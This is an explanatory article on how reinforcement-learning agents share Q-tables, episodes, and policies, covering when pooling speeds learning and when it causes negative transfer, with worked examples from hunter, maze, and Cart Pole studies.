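# Sharing what reinforcement-learning agents have learned: when it speeds learning and when it causes negative transfer

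## What learning agents can share, and how help and harm are measured

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards the actions that bring more reward. Engineers use the method to train game-playing programs, robots and language models. Learning this way takes many attempts, so researchers often let agents share what they have learned instead of starting each one from nothing. Sharing can make a group learn many times faster, but it can also leave an agent worse off than if it had learned alone.

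Pooling means that one agent uses experience, values, policies, gradients or weights that another agent produced. An agent that learns only from its own experience is an independent learner. Negative transfer occurs when an agent that pools learns more slowly, or ends up performing worse, than an independent learner with the same training budget. *A Survey on Transfer Learning for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Da Silva and Costa, 2019) attributes it to unprincipled reuse, in which an agent takes in knowledge unrelated to its own task.

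### The task and the Q-table

Researchers describe a task as a Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of states, actions, transition probabilities (how likely each next state is after a given action in a given state), rewards, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A recorded attempt at the task is called an episode, or a rollout when the agent is a language model. It lists the state, action, reward and next state at each step.

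The Q-value of an action in a state is the estimated long-run reward from taking that action there and acting well afterwards. In a small task the agent can keep these estimates in a table, the Q-table; a larger task calls for a neural network that approximates the table. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, improves the table one step at a time. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in state s′, the agent sets

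Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)]

Here α is the learning rate, which controls how far one observation moves the estimate, and the maximum runs over all actions a′ available in s′.

A delivery robot learns with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9. At a junction, its estimate for turning left is 4. It turns left, collects a reward of 1, and arrives in a corridor where the best action has an estimate of 10. The bracketed term is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, so the new estimate for turning left is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 10 = 4.6.

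The corridor's value of 10 was only an estimate. Suppose the robot had instead copied a mistaken value of 20 from another agent. The same step would then give 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 19 = 5.5. The error would start to spread backwards through the table, into states for which the robot copied nothing.

According to Da Silva and Costa, Q-learning eventually finds the true values if the agent visits every state-action pair infinitely often, the rewards are bounded, and the learning rate is suitable. In practice, the first condition is the hardest to meet. Much of the case for pooling depends on coverage, which is the share of state-action pairs that an agent, or the group together, has tried often enough to estimate.

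### Learning from another policy's data

An on-policy method learns from data that the current policy produced, while an off-policy method can learn from data that another policy produced. Q-learning is off-policy because its update uses the best next action, whatever the agent does next. It can therefore learn from another agent's steps unchanged.

On-policy methods cannot use episodes sent by another agent without correction, because they estimate how good the learner's current policy is and those episodes are evidence about the sender's policy. The usual correction weights each sample by the importance ratio, which is the probability of the action under the learner's policy divided by its probability under the sender's. If the learner would take an action with probability 0.6 and the sender took it with probability 0.2, the ratio is 3 and the sample counts three times. Over a whole episode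 the ratios multiply. Ten steps at 1.5 each give a weight of about 58, so a few episodes can dominate the estimate. The sender must also have tried every action that the learner might take, because weighting cannot make up for missing data.

The importance ratio for a whole episode has the transition probabilities in both its numerator and its denominator. They cancel only if both agents acted in the same MDP, in which case the agents can compute the ratio without knowing them. If the environments differ, a ratio computed from the policies alone corrects for the difference in policy but not the difference in environment.

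### What can pass from one agent to another

Learning agents can share several kinds of information, each with different requirements for the receiver. *Transfer Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. A new runner could receive recorded runs, a learned model of the physics, an expert's policy or an expert's value estimates. Agents built on neural networks can also exchange gradients and weights.

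To share episodes, agents need the same states and actions, and environments that respond to those actions in the same way. Their rewards may differ, provided the receiving agent can recompute them from the recorded states.

Sharing Q-values requires agents to have more in common than sharing policies does, because each Q-value combines rewards, transitions and the discount factor into a single number. A steady reward of 1 per step is worth 10 at a discount factor of 0.9 and 100 at 0.99. If one agent's rewards are twice another's in otherwise identical tasks, its Q-values are also twice as large, but the best policy is the same. The two agents could safely exchange policies, but exchanging Q-values would corrupt their Q-tables.

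A policy transfers well if the receiver has the same states and actions and the same actions work well for it. The receiver can copy the policy or learn from it by distillation, which trains one policy to imitate the action probabilities of one or more others, even if their networks have different shapes. Zhu and colleagues warn that distillation may not suit deep Q-learning agents, which learn values and have no explicit policy to train. *FAST* (Capurso, Piccoli and Bacciu, 2025) instead lets a borrowed policy drive a simulated racing car for a fixed number of steps while the learner's own policy trains on the resulting data. This works only with an off-policy learner.

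A gradient is the list of small changes to a network's weights that would most increase reward, as estimated from one batch of data. It is valid only near the weights at which the sender computed it, so the receiver needs the same network with nearly the same weights. An agent can load another agent's weights as long as both networks have the same architecture. Averaging two sets of weights is riskier because two networks can compute the same function with their internal units in a different order, and their average may compute nothing useful. Agents that average weights therefore usually start from the same network and average again at intervals. The updates each agent makes between averages are called its local steps. In parameter sharing, several agents use one set of weights throughout, so they have nothing to exchange.

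### Five ways in which agents can differ

Agents differ in experience when they face the same MDP but visit different parts of it. If two robots work in separate rooms of a warehouse, each fills only half of its Q-table, and a merged table covers both rooms. Woo, Joshi and Chi (2023), in *The Blessing of Heterogeneity in Federated Q-Learning*, show that the agents need only cover the task collectively. Merging still takes some care, because if one robot has learned a value of 10 and the other has left that entry at its initial 0, a plain average records 5.

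Agents differ in skill when one has learned more than another, and the less skilled agent can overtake the other during training. Castagna (2025), in *Expert-Free Online Transfer Learning in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describes how a teacher's advice helps a novice at first, goes out of date as the student improves, and may then overwrite better policies the student has learned.

Environment heterogeneity means that the agents face MDPs with different transitions or rewards, even if the task is nominally the same. Suppose two robots must each get through a door, for a reward of 10, with γ = 0.9. The doors look identical, but one opens with a push and the other with a pull. The robot at the push door learns a Q-value of 10 for pushing and 9 for pulling (a wasted attempt, then a push). The other robot learns the reverse. Averaging the two tables gives both actions a value of 9.5,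 so neither robot can tell from the result which action opens its door. More practice before averaging would not help, because both tables were already correct. *Beyond Easy Clients* (2026), a paper on robot navigation, reports that, according to earlier theory, averaging policies across different environments leads to a solution that falls further short of the best as the environments grow less alike.

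Teammates have different roles when they act in the same environment but need to behave differently. In a simulated football game in *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?* (2025), the trained players divide their efforts between the ball and the opponent. Players that share one network's parameters can still behave differently if the network's input includes each player's number.

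Agents differ in task when they pursue different goals, such as opening a drawer and stacking blocks. In one respect, this is a milder difference than one in environment. *On Global Convergence Rates for Federated Softmax Policy Gradient under Heterogeneous Environments* (2025) proves that when agents have the same transitions but different rewards, the group's problem is a single MDP whose reward is the average of theirs. Some deterministic policy, which always takes the same action in the same state, is therefore best for the group.

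The two doors show how this fails when the transitions differ. A shared policy that always pushes earns 10 at one door and 0 at the other, an average of 5. A shared policy that tosses a coin at every attempt earns about 9.1 at both. However, optimising the average reward doesn't guarantee a good result for each agent. If one agent earns its reward by going left and another by going right, the average favours neither direction, and both would do better alone.

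Hu, Pu and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use a different classification. They compare agents within one shared game and list differences in what an agent observes, how the world changes the agent, how the agent changes the world, its objective and its policy. They omit experience because their definitions compare the agents, not the data each has gathered. Their "policy heterogeneity" also covers both a novice beside an expert and a goalkeeper beside a striker. Pooling requires distinguishing these cases, because the novice should usually copy the expert, but the goalkeeper should not copy the striker. There is also no agreed way to measure any of these differences. Hu and colleagues propose a distance between agents. Capurso and colleagues propose a similarity score built from video frames and task descriptions, while noting that no measure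 of similarity between policies and agents is universally accepted.

### Measuring help and harm

Taylor and Stone (2009), in *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains*, set out the measures that later surveys repeat. The initial advantage, or jumpstart, is the gain in performance before any practice on the task. Time to threshold is the practice an agent needs to reach a chosen level. Total reward is the area under the learning curve, and final performance is the level at which the curve flattens out. Here are invented scores for two agents:

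| Episodes of practice | 0 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent learner | 0 | 10 | 30 | 60 | 85 | 90 |
| Pooled agent | 30 | 50 | 65 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

The pooled agent starts 30 points ahead and reaches a score of 50 after 100 episodes, while the independent learner needs about 270. With straight lines between the points, the pooled agent's total reward over 500 episodes is 30,500, compared with 23,000 for the independent learner. But the pooled agent finishes 20 points lower and never reaches 80, which the independent learner passes at about 380 episodes. If both curves then stay flat, the independent learner overtakes it on total reward at episode 875. At 500 episodes, then, total reward shows that sharing helped, while the final score shows negative transfer.

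Taylor and Stone accept that a method may do better on some measures and worse on others, and they recommend reporting several. Single summary figures are less reliable than they look. Three surveys each define the "transfer ratio" differently. Taylor and Stone divide the gain in total reward by the independent learner's total, which gives 0.33 for the curves above. Da Silva and Costa divide the transfer learner's total by the independent learner's and would get 1.33. Zhu and colleagues divide the final performances and would get 0.78, which counts as harm. Taylor and Stone's ratio also changes if every episode includes a fixed bonus. Adding 100 points to each score lowers it from 0.33 to 0.10, although neither agent behaves any differently.

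Error in the Q-values is a poor substitute for any of these measures, because an agent with larger errors can still choose better actions. Suppose two actions are truly worth 10 and 9. An agent that estimates them at 9.4 and 9.6 is off by only 0.6 on each but picks the wrong action, while an agent that estimates them at 20 and 19 is off by 10 on each but picks the right one.

### Compared with whom?

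Suppose ten agents practise for 1,000 episodes each and pool what they learn. Comparing an agent in the group with an independent learner trained for 1,000 episodes shows whether the agent gains by joining. Comparing it with one trained for 10,000 episodes shows how much of the group's data the pooling method uses. Woo and colleagues have this second comparison in mind when they prove a speedup "as if all trajectories are centrally processed".

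Suppose an independent learner scores 60 after 1,000 episodes and 90 after 10,000, and ten agents pool 1,000 episodes each. If the pooled score is 85, sharing raised the score by 25 points, but spreading the data over ten agents lowered it by 5. A pooled score of 62 is only two points better than learning alone, despite ten times the data, and a score of 50 is negative transfer. A paper that compared the pooled score only with 60 would count both 62 and 85 as successes, and one that compared it only with 90 would count both 50 and 85 as failures. The comparison with 90 also leaves out time, since ten agents practise in parallel, while a single robot would need ten times as long to collect the same episodes.

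When environments differ, the source of the episodes matters. A robot would learn all it needed from far fewer than 10,000 episodes at its own door. If the 10,000 episodes mixed both kinds of door, it would learn that pushing and pulling are equally good. *Bayesian transfer for offline Q-learning with multi-task Gaussian processes* (Guo, 2026) studies learners that have a fixed dataset and cannot collect more. Its controls include a learner with only its own task's data and one that receives the same number of other datasets, picked at random. The random control separates the benefit of choosing good sources from the benefit of having more data.

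The measured benefit of transfer also depends on whether the sender's training is counted. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) calls the setting weak transfer if it is left out and strong transfer if it is included. Suppose a policy took 5,000 episodes to train elsewhere and saves a newcomer 2,000. In the weak setting, the newcomer is 2,000 episodes ahead. In the strong setting, the two agents together have used 3,000 more episodes than the newcomer would have needed alone, and sharing the policy reduces total training only once a third newcomer uses it. Taylor and Stone found that most of the methods they surveyed left out the sender's training time. Agents that learn side by side also have to communicate, and Da Silva and Costa doubt whether a small gain in performance should count as effective transfer if it requires much heavier traffic.

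## Two simulated hunters that share a policy or their episodes

Pooling is simplest when agents differ only in what they have seen. Tan (1993), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether learning agents that communicate outperform the same number of agents that don't, and what drawbacks communication has. According to Tan, nobody had made that comparison before.

Tan's agents were hunters that chased randomly moving prey on a grid. At each step, every hunter and every prey moved one cell up, down, left or right. A hunter earned a reward for reaching the prey's cell and a penalty for each move without a capture, so short chases earned more in total than long ones.

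A hunter could see only a square area around itself. If the closest prey was inside the square, the hunter's state was the prey's position relative to its own. If no prey was in sight, the hunter was in a single default state. For a hunter that sees two cells in each direction, (−2, 2) means the prey is in the lower left corner of its view. Such a hunter has 25 + 1 = 26 states and four actions, so its Q-table has only 104 entries.

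The hunters learned by Q-learning and chose their actions with these probabilities:

p(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) / T) / Σ exp(Q(s, b) / T)

The sum runs over the four actions b, and the temperature T controls how random the choice is. All Q-values started equal, so an untrained hunter moved at random. As learning made the Q-values differ, the hunter increasingly favoured the moves with higher values.

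The main sharing experiments used two hunters and one prey. Each hunter could capture the prey alone but could not see the other hunter, and the first capture ended the trial. The prey moved the same way whichever hunter was chasing it, so both hunters faced practically the same MDP.

### Four ways of sharing

In the simplest arrangement, both hunters used a single Q-table, which one of them kept. At each step, the other sent its current state, received an action, carried it out and reported the reward. The table therefore got two updates per time step instead of one. Hunters that shared a table converged much faster than two independent learners.

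Tan also had each hunter keep its own table and average it with its partner's every 10, 50 or 200 steps. All three intervals beat independent learning, and the best one depended on how far the hunters could see.

Hunters could also exchange episodes. When one hunter caught the prey, it sent its partner the full record of the chase, and the partner replayed it from start to finish, updating its own table as if it had made those moves itself. Because Q-learning is off-policy, these updates need no correction. But learning from a capture this way is slow, because each update in a forward replay uses the next state's value before the replay has changed it. The effect of the capture therefore moves back only one step per replay.

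Finally, Tan replaced the peer's episodes with those of an expert that always took the shortest path to the prey. Novices that received these episodes learned fastest of all.

Tan shows the gains as learning curves over 500 trials and gives no single figure for the speedup. Early in training, every form of sharing beat independent learning, and learning from the expert's episodes beat the other forms, both by statistically significant margins. Tan found no conclusive evidence that any of the three ways of sharing between peers was better than the others.

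The hunters' final performance was the same with or without sharing. This is expected with Q-learning on a fixed task that each hunter can master alone, because extra data gets them to the same policy sooner. However, Ellowitz (2008), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning and Genetic Policy Sharing*, simulated a population of agents in a changing environment and found that sharing policies improved their final performance as well as their learning speed.

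The methods differ more in how much communication they require than in how much they help. With a shared table, each hunter communicates at most one state, one action and one reward per step. Exchanging episodes requires about the same amount for two hunters, but more for larger groups because each hunter sends its episodes to every partner. Averaging requires each hunter to send its whole table. For the 104-entry table above, that is about 10 entries per step if the hunters average every 10 steps, and about half an entry if they average every 200. If hunters see four cells in each direction instead of two, the table grows to 328 entries and the traffic triples.

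### Why averaging did no harm

Averaging a learned value with an initial zero halves it, but a hunter chooses by comparing the values of its four actions within one state. Suppose one hunter has learned values of 0.6 for left, 0.4 for down and −0.1 for each of the other two moves, and its partner has never been in that state. The averages are 0.3, 0.2, −0.05 and −0.05. Left is still the best move, and the partner now has a useful estimate. The gaps between the values are smaller, so both hunters will act more randomly there for a while.

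Averaging can still put the actions in the wrong order. If the partner had tried only down, and valued it at 0.4, the averages would be 0.3 for left and 0.4 for down. Further practice by either of Tan's hunters corrected such errors, because the hunters had the same task and abilities and their tables were therefore converging on the same correct values. Further practice could not do this for the robots at the push and pull doors, because their correct values differed.

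The hunters also started together and learned at about the same pace, so neither table was much worse than the other. Later experiments found that plain averaging works poorly when one agent is far more skilled than the other. Tan had already suggested that a hunter could adopt its partner's decisions only where it lacked confidence in its own, which would address this problem.

### More hunters, or a better one

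Two years before Tan, Whitehead (1991) worked out how much a group could gain in theory. In the model, n untrained Q-learners watch one another and learn from every step they observe. The expected time to learn a best path falls towards its minimum at a rate of 1/n. At first the agents have no reward to learn from, so they wander until one finds the goal by chance, and n agents search n times as fast as one.

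The proof requires strong assumptions: actions are deterministic and can be undone in one step, only the goal gives a reward, and every agent correctly perceives every other agent's state, action and reward.

Even then, a larger group may not be enough. Suppose 55% of the random moves that change an agent's distance from the goal take it further away. The search time grows by a factor of about 0.55/0.45, or 1.22, for each step added to the maximum distance from the goal. Ten more steps multiply the search time by about 7.4, so making up the difference would take more than seven times as many agents.

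A skilled partner helps far more than an untrained one. Whitehead proved that a novice watching an expert can learn in time proportional to the length of the solution, however large the state space. The novice must give up and start again if it fails for too long, because otherwise it can drift into states that the expert never visits, where watching the expert doesn't help. This fits the advantage Tan found for expert episodes, since an untrained peer mostly wanders during a chase, while every step the expert takes leads towards the prey.

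In *Cooperation and Coordination Between Fuzzy Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Berenji and Vengerov interpret Whitehead's result to mean that K agents that each learn for N steps can do no better than one agent that learns for K × N steps. We can't tell from Tan's curves how close the sharing hunters came to this limit, because Tan compared them only with independent hunters given the same number of trials.

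Berenji and Vengerov did make the longer comparison, in a world that their agents could only partly observe. Each agent had its own copy of the world, and all of them used and updated one policy. These agents outperformed independent agents that had each practised K times as long, so the ceiling did not hold outside Whitehead's assumptions.

The same sharing made agents do much worse than independent learners when the agents lived in one world and competed for the same short-lived rewards. Berenji and Vengerov blame the loss of diversity. They ran a good control in which each agent instead shared with a counterpart in a parallel world, and the benefit returned. Tan's two hunters avoided the problem because they had only one prey to chase.

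### Hunters with a short view

Tan also found a case in which sharing slowed learning. Here the hunters shared what they currently saw, instead of what they had learned.

Tan first gave a single hunter a scout, which moved at random and could not capture prey. At each step the scout reported its move and what it saw. The hunter tracked the scout's position, so it could work out where the prey the scout saw was relative to the hunter. It used this information whenever it could not see any prey itself. With the scout, the hunter took fewer steps to capture prey, and the benefit grew with the scout's range of vision.

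Tan then had two hunters scout for each other. With the longest range tested, they beat independent hunters both during training and in the final tests, where they always took the action with the highest Q-value. With the middle range, they did better only in the tests. With the shortest range, they did no better in the tests and worse during training, which is negative transfer in learning speed.

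Tan's explanation is that a short-sighted hunter could not keep the prey in view long enough for its partner to learn how to catch up. The size of the table probably made this worse. Unlike sharing episodes, which adds data to a table of fixed size, sharing sight adds new states, because the prey can now appear at distances that the hunter could never see alone. Each new state needs its own practice, and brief, broken glimpses provide little of it.

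A larger table slows learning at first but can lead to better final performance. In another experiment, a capture required both hunters to be on the prey's cell or next to it. Hunters that could see each other learned slowly at first, then overtook independent hunters and settled at a level the independent hunters never reached. With two prey on the grid, independent hunters often chased different ones and both failed. Hunters that also reported what they saw learned even more slowly at first but performed best in the end.

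Later work gives reason to doubt that this trade is always worthwhile. Atif, Haji and colleagues (2026), in *Embodiment-Induced Coordination Regimes in Tabular Multi-Agent Q-Learning*, compared independent with centralised Q-learning in a predator-prey grid world where agents had limited speed and stamina. Centralised learning had no consistent advantage and often did worse, even when the agents could observe everything. They were studying how to coordinate a team, which is different from two hunters pooling practice at a task each can do alone.

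### Two agents balancing a pole

Tan's results suggest that agents with the same task should exchange everything. But Nunes and Oliveira, in *On Learning by Exchanging Advice*, warned that too much exchange could send all the agents down the same path and waste their exploration. Souza, Ramos and Ralha (2019), in *Experience Sharing Between Cooperative Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested agents that choose more carefully what to send.

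Their task was Cart Pole, in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. Each step with the pole up earns 1 point, and an episode ends after at most 200 steps. An agent finished the task when it scored at least 199 in ten consecutive episodes, and failed if it did not do so within 1,000 episodes.

Each agent trained its own neural network on its own copy of the task. In a method called experience replay, it stored up to 20,000 steps in a buffer and updated the network on 32 of them after every new step. At the end of each episode, a partner could add up to 128 of its own steps to the agent's buffer. Souza and colleagues compared several ways of choosing which steps to share.

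In random sharing, the sender picked steps at random. In focused sharing, the receiver first divided the states into bins and marked every combination of bin and action for which it had ten or fewer examples. The sender then picked steps only from the marked combinations. Another method shared the steps where the sender's value estimate had been furthest off. The agents in those runs also replayed such steps more often, so they had a separate baseline. Souza and colleagues collected 100 results for each method, from 100 single agents or 50 pairs.

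| Method | Mean episodes to finish | Failures out of 100 | Change from baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary replay, alone | 318 | 0 | baseline |
| Random sharing | 318 | 0 | 0.2% more |
| Focused sharing | 154 | 0 | 51.4% fewer |
| Surprise-based replay, alone | 300 | 0 | baseline |
| Sharing surprising steps | 460 | 26 | 53.1% more |
| Sharing steps both surprising and new | 207 | 5 | 31.1% fewer |

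Random sharing had no effect on the average, even though the two pole-balancing agents had the same task and the same abilities. This is probably partly because they made one update per step of their own, however much their partner sent, so borrowed data changed what they learned from but did not give them more updates. Tan's hunters, by contrast, made an extra update for every step they borrowed. A random sample from a partner at the same stage would also contain many situations the receiver already knew well. Focused sharing used the same limit of 128 steps to improve coverage.

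Sharing the surprising steps harmed learning, and the mean understates the harm because each failure counts as exactly 1,000 episodes. Souza and colleagues suspect that new steps kept arriving with top priority for replay, which prevented the agents from replaying their older experience before the buffer discarded it. The sender also judged surprise by its own estimates, so the steps it sent may not have been the ones the receiver still needed to learn from.

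Two agents with focused sharing needed about 309 episodes between them, close to the 318 that one agent needed alone, so they wasted little of their joint practice. Larger groups were less efficient. The median agent needed 254 episodes alone, 111 in a pair, 99 in a group of four and 123 in a group of ten. The group of ten therefore used roughly 1,230 episodes in total for each member to learn what a lone agent learned in 254. There was no limit on how many steps an agent could receive, so nine partners could send it 1,152 after an episode in which it had taken at most 200 itself.

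Cart Pole is an easy case for this kind of selection because only four numbers describe its state. Dividing each into ten bins would give 10,000 combinations. With twenty numbers, the same grid would have 10²⁰ combinations, almost all of them empty, so looking for states that are new to the receiver would no longer narrow the choice.

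## Averaging value tables when agents differ in skill

Tan's two hunters learned at about the same pace, so averaging their Q-tables did no lasting damage. Averaging is riskier when one agent has learned more than the other. Suppose every step gives a reward of −1, and in some state the true values are −4 for going right and −6 for going left. Agent A has learned both values. Agent B has learned the value of going right but has never tried going left, so its entry for left is still the initial 0.

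| | Right | Left | Preferred action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | −4 | −6 | right |
| Agent B | −4 | 0 (untried) | left |
| Plain average | −4 | −3 | left |
| Average of tried entries only | −4 | −6 | right |

After plain averaging, A prefers the worse action. When every step has a negative reward, an untried entry of 0 is higher than any correct value. This is useful when an agent learns alone, because it makes B try left and find out what happens. A had already learned this, but it must now go left four times at a learning rate of 0.1, or 41 times at a rate of 0.01, before its estimate drops below −4 again.

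Ignoring untried entries fixes this case, but it would fail if B had gone left even once. B's entry for left would then be −0.6 (at a learning rate of 0.1), the average would be −3.3, and A would still switch to the worse action. A more reliable rule accounts for how often each agent has tried each action.

Cunningham and Cao, in *Non-Reciprocating Sharing Methods in Cooperative Q-Learning Environments*, measured how much such counts help. Their agents learned to cross an 8 × 8 maze from the same starting cell, with a penalty of 1.5 per step and a reward of 20 at the goal. In experience counting, each agent counts its tries for each entry in its Q-table. After every step, all the agents set each entry to the value held by the agent with the most tries for it. Over the first 60 episodes, agents learning alone needed an average of 45.0 steps per episode. Groups of eight needed 37.9 with plain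 averaging and 12.4 with experience counting. Eight agents sharing one table needed 12.2, so experience counting achieved almost all of the possible benefit.

In the same experiments, negative transfer occurred when one agent averaged its table with a partner's after every step while the partner learned alone. The averaging agent did worse than an independent learner because each average pulled its newly learned values back towards the partner's outdated ones. With seven such partners, it did slightly better than an independent learner, at 42.6 steps.

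### One expertness score for each hunter

Experience counting requires a second table as large as the first. It takes less memory to give each agent a single expertise score and use the scores to weight whole tables. Nili Ahmadabadi, Asadpour and Nakano (2001) call this weighted strategy sharing in *Cooperative Q-learning* and tested it on a harder version of Tan's hunting task.

Three hunters learned to catch prey in a 10 × 10 area. They could turn and change speed, and a hunter caught the prey by coming within half a unit of it. The reward for a capture was 5 or 10 points, and the penalty for every other move was 0.01, 0.1 or 1, which gave six combinations to test. In the easy version the prey moved at random. In the hard version it fled as if the hunter and the walls were electric charges repelling it. Only one hunter was in the area at a time, so the hunters could not disturb each other's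 practice.

To create differences in skill, the experimenters let one hunter practise for six trials, another for three and the last for one, then repeated the cycle. Over 1,000 trials, the hunters practised for 600, 300 and 100 trials. They shared their tables after every 50 trials. In a separate condition, all three practised equally.

When hunter i shares, it replaces its table with a weighted average of its own table and those of the hunters with higher scores. If e(i) is the score of hunter i, the "learning from experts" rule sets these weights:

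w(i, i) = 1 − c

w(i, j) = c · [e(j) − e(i)] / Σ [e(k) − e(i)], if e(j) > e(i)

w(i, j) = 0 for every other hunter j

The sum runs over all hunters k that score higher than i. The constant c sets how much a hunter relies on others. Nili Ahmadabadi and colleagues call it impressibility and set it to 0.7. The hunter with the highest score has nobody to learn from, so it keeps its own table.

Suppose the three hunters score 600, 300 and 100. The weakest is 500 points behind the best and 200 behind the middle one. It gives its own table a weight of 0.3, the best hunter's 0.7 × 500/700 = 0.5, and the middle hunter's 0.7 × 200/700 = 0.2. The middle hunter gives 0.3 to its own table and 0.7 to the best hunter's.

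In the example of left and right, A scores higher, so it keeps its values of −4 for right and −6 for left. B's value for right stays at −4, and its value for left becomes 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × (−6) = −4.2. B now prefers right, the correct action, by only 0.2.

### What should count as expertness?

Nili Ahmadabadi and colleagues tried six ways to score a hunter. The first was the obvious one, its total rewards minus its total punishments. They doubted that this was right, because a hunter that has failed often has learned what to avoid, while a beginner has had little chance to fail. So they also tried adding rewards and punishments together as a measure of total experience, counting only rewards, and counting only punishments. The other two scores used the change in net reward since the last sharing and the inverse of the number of moves per capture.

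They also tried to reduce communication by sending only the positive entries of each table, or only the negative ones. The table below gives the percentage improvement over hunters that did not share, averaged over the six combinations of reward and punishment. A negative percentage means that sharing made the hunters slower to catch the prey.

| Sharing method | Equal practice, random prey | Equal practice, evasive prey | Unequal practice, random prey | Unequal practice, evasive prey |
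|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 0.0 | −3.1 | −2.7 | −7.6 |
| Rewards plus punishments | −0.1 | 0.9 | 7.6 | 13.9 |
| Rewards only | 0.4 | −2.0 | 9.9 | 14.2 |
| Punishments only | 0.2 | −0.2 | 8.3 | 14.4 |
| Rewards minus punishments | −1.4 | −3.3 | −15.3 | −51.2 |
| Recent change in net reward | 0.7 | −1.3 | −7.5 | −47.5 |
| Inverse of moves per capture | 2.1 | −0.5 | −6.3 | −0.7 |
| Positive entries only | −5.0 | −17.7 | 0.8 | −1.7 |
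| Negative entries only | −23.4 | −65.1 | −5.8 | −44.8 |

With equal practice, sharing whole tables made little difference, whichever score the hunters used. Part of the reason is that each visit moves an entry only slightly at a learning rate of 0.01, and averaging does not add these small changes together. If three hunters each move the same entry by 0.3, the average also moves by 0.3, the same as if each had learned alone. Adding the three changes would have moved it by 0.9.

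Tan did find a benefit from averaging between equally skilled agents, so the details of the task matter. A follow-up, *Expertness Based Cooperative Q-Learning* (Nili Ahmadabadi and Asadpour, 2002), notes that plain averaging helped a little in the runs that converged quickly and did better on easier versions of the problem.

When agents had unequal practice, three of the scores produced gains of 8% to 14%, while plain averaging did harm. Abed-Alguni, Paul and colleagues found a similar pattern in *A comparison study of cooperative Q-learning algorithms for independent learners*, which used a simulated taxi task and several shortest-path problems. Sharing Q-values helped learners with unequal experience, especially when they shared often, but made no difference when experience was equal. Most of the sharing rules worked about equally well.

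The choice of score mattered far more for the hunters. Subtracting punishments from rewards worked very badly with evasive prey because it ranked the hunters in the wrong order. *Expertness Measuring in Cooperative Learning*, by Nili Ahmadabadi, Asadpur and colleagues, reports that catching this prey took more than 1,000 moves on average. At 0.1 per move, a chase that long loses 100 points and earns at most 10. Every chase therefore lowers the total, so the hunter with the most practice ends up with the lowest score. That hunter then had to take 70% of its values from hunters that knew less.

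The weighting rule can hide this mistake. Under a simpler rule, each hunter's weight is its score divided by the sum of all the scores. If the scores are −600, −300 and −100, the minus signs cancel and the most practised hunter, with −600, correctly gets a weight of 0.6. Nili Ahmadabadi and Asadpour found that net reward did help under this rule. But the rule fails if the scores add up to zero, and it leaves all the hunters with identical tables.

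Net reward also worked well on a different task, in which pairs of robots pushed an object to a target. Three pairs practised in the same 6:3:1 ratio for 50,000 trials. Without sharing, they needed 25 to 28 moves, depending on the size of the punishment. Plain averaging saved at most one move. All four scores based on total rewards or punishments, including net reward, cut the moves by 14% to 25%. A practised pair lost at most about 3 points for each reward of 10, so practice raised its net reward.

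Sharing only part of a table did harm even when the hunters were equally practised. The receiver treated every missing entry as 0, which repeats the error in the opening example across the whole table. These zeros also narrowed the gaps between good and bad actions, so the hunters chose more randomly. Nili Ahmadabadi and colleagues add that negative entries are worse to share. Their more convincing explanation is that successful actions are rare, so a hunter that receives only negative entries misses the knowledge it is least likely to find by itself. Their other explanation, that the hunters' choice rule hardly separates two negative values, can't be right because the rule depends only on the difference between values: −1 and −2 give the same probabilities as 2 and 1.

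### How a novice comes to look expert

Counting only punishments gave the best result with evasive prey, but Nili Ahmadabadi and Asadpour found that it can undo what the group has learned. Early on, the hunter with the most punishments has practised most. Once that hunter is skilled, it receives few further punishments, while a less skilled hunter keeps receiving them.

Suppose the most practised hunter now needs 20 moves per capture, the next one needs 50, and each move adds 1 punishment point. In one cycle, the first hunter completes six trials and collects 120 points, while the second completes three and collects 150. The less skilled hunter is therefore catching up, and once its score is higher, the better hunter starts copying it.

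In the runs with a reward of 5 and a punishment of 1, the learning curves settled and then got worse. The decline began sooner with larger punishments. Nili Ahmadabadi and Asadpour conclude that when punishments are high, hunters using this score must stop sharing once they have converged, which requires detecting when that happens.

Sharing can also spread errors from a faulty table. In another experiment, Nili Ahmadabadi and Asadpour filled one hunter's table with random numbers between 0 and 1, and sharing passed the errors to the other hunters. This badly affected plain averaging and three of the scores: net reward, rewards plus punishments, and punishments only. Most correct values in this task were negative, so the random numbers made actions look better than they were, just as B's 0 for an untried action did.

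Scoring hunters only by their rewards was among the methods harmed least. This is probably because a hunter with a useless table wanders longer and collects more punishments, which raises its score under any method that counts punishments as experience. But it earns a reward only by catching prey.

When the experimenters added random noise to every entry the hunters sent, plain averaging was one of the least affected methods, because independent errors partly cancel. A weighted rule relies more heavily on one or two tables, so less of the noise cancels.

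### Experts in different places

A single score also fails when each agent is expert in a different part of the task. *An extension of weighted strategy sharing in cooperative Q-learning for specialized agents* (Eshgh and Ahmadabadi, 2002) compared scores for the whole table, for a portion of it and for individual states. The robots learned in a maze with three sections, each with its own goal. A robot could move between sections but rarely did during a trial, so each learned mainly the section it started in.

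*Co-operative Q-Learning* (Blackmore), the report of a course project at MIT, found that plain averaging made the robots perform significantly worse than learning alone. With one score per robot, they took slightly more steps to reach a goal than independent learners. With a score for each section or state, they took less than half as many.

Suppose a robot in the north section has a score of 500 and one in the south has 400, with an impressibility of 0.8. If each robot has a single score, the southern robot gives the northern robot's table a weight of 0.8 everywhere, including the south, where that table is nearly empty. An entry that the southern robot correctly learned as 10 shrinks to 2. The northern robot takes nothing from the southern robot because its own score is higher, so it learns nothing about the south. If each robot has a separate score for each section, it keeps what it learned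 about its own section and takes the rest from the other robot.

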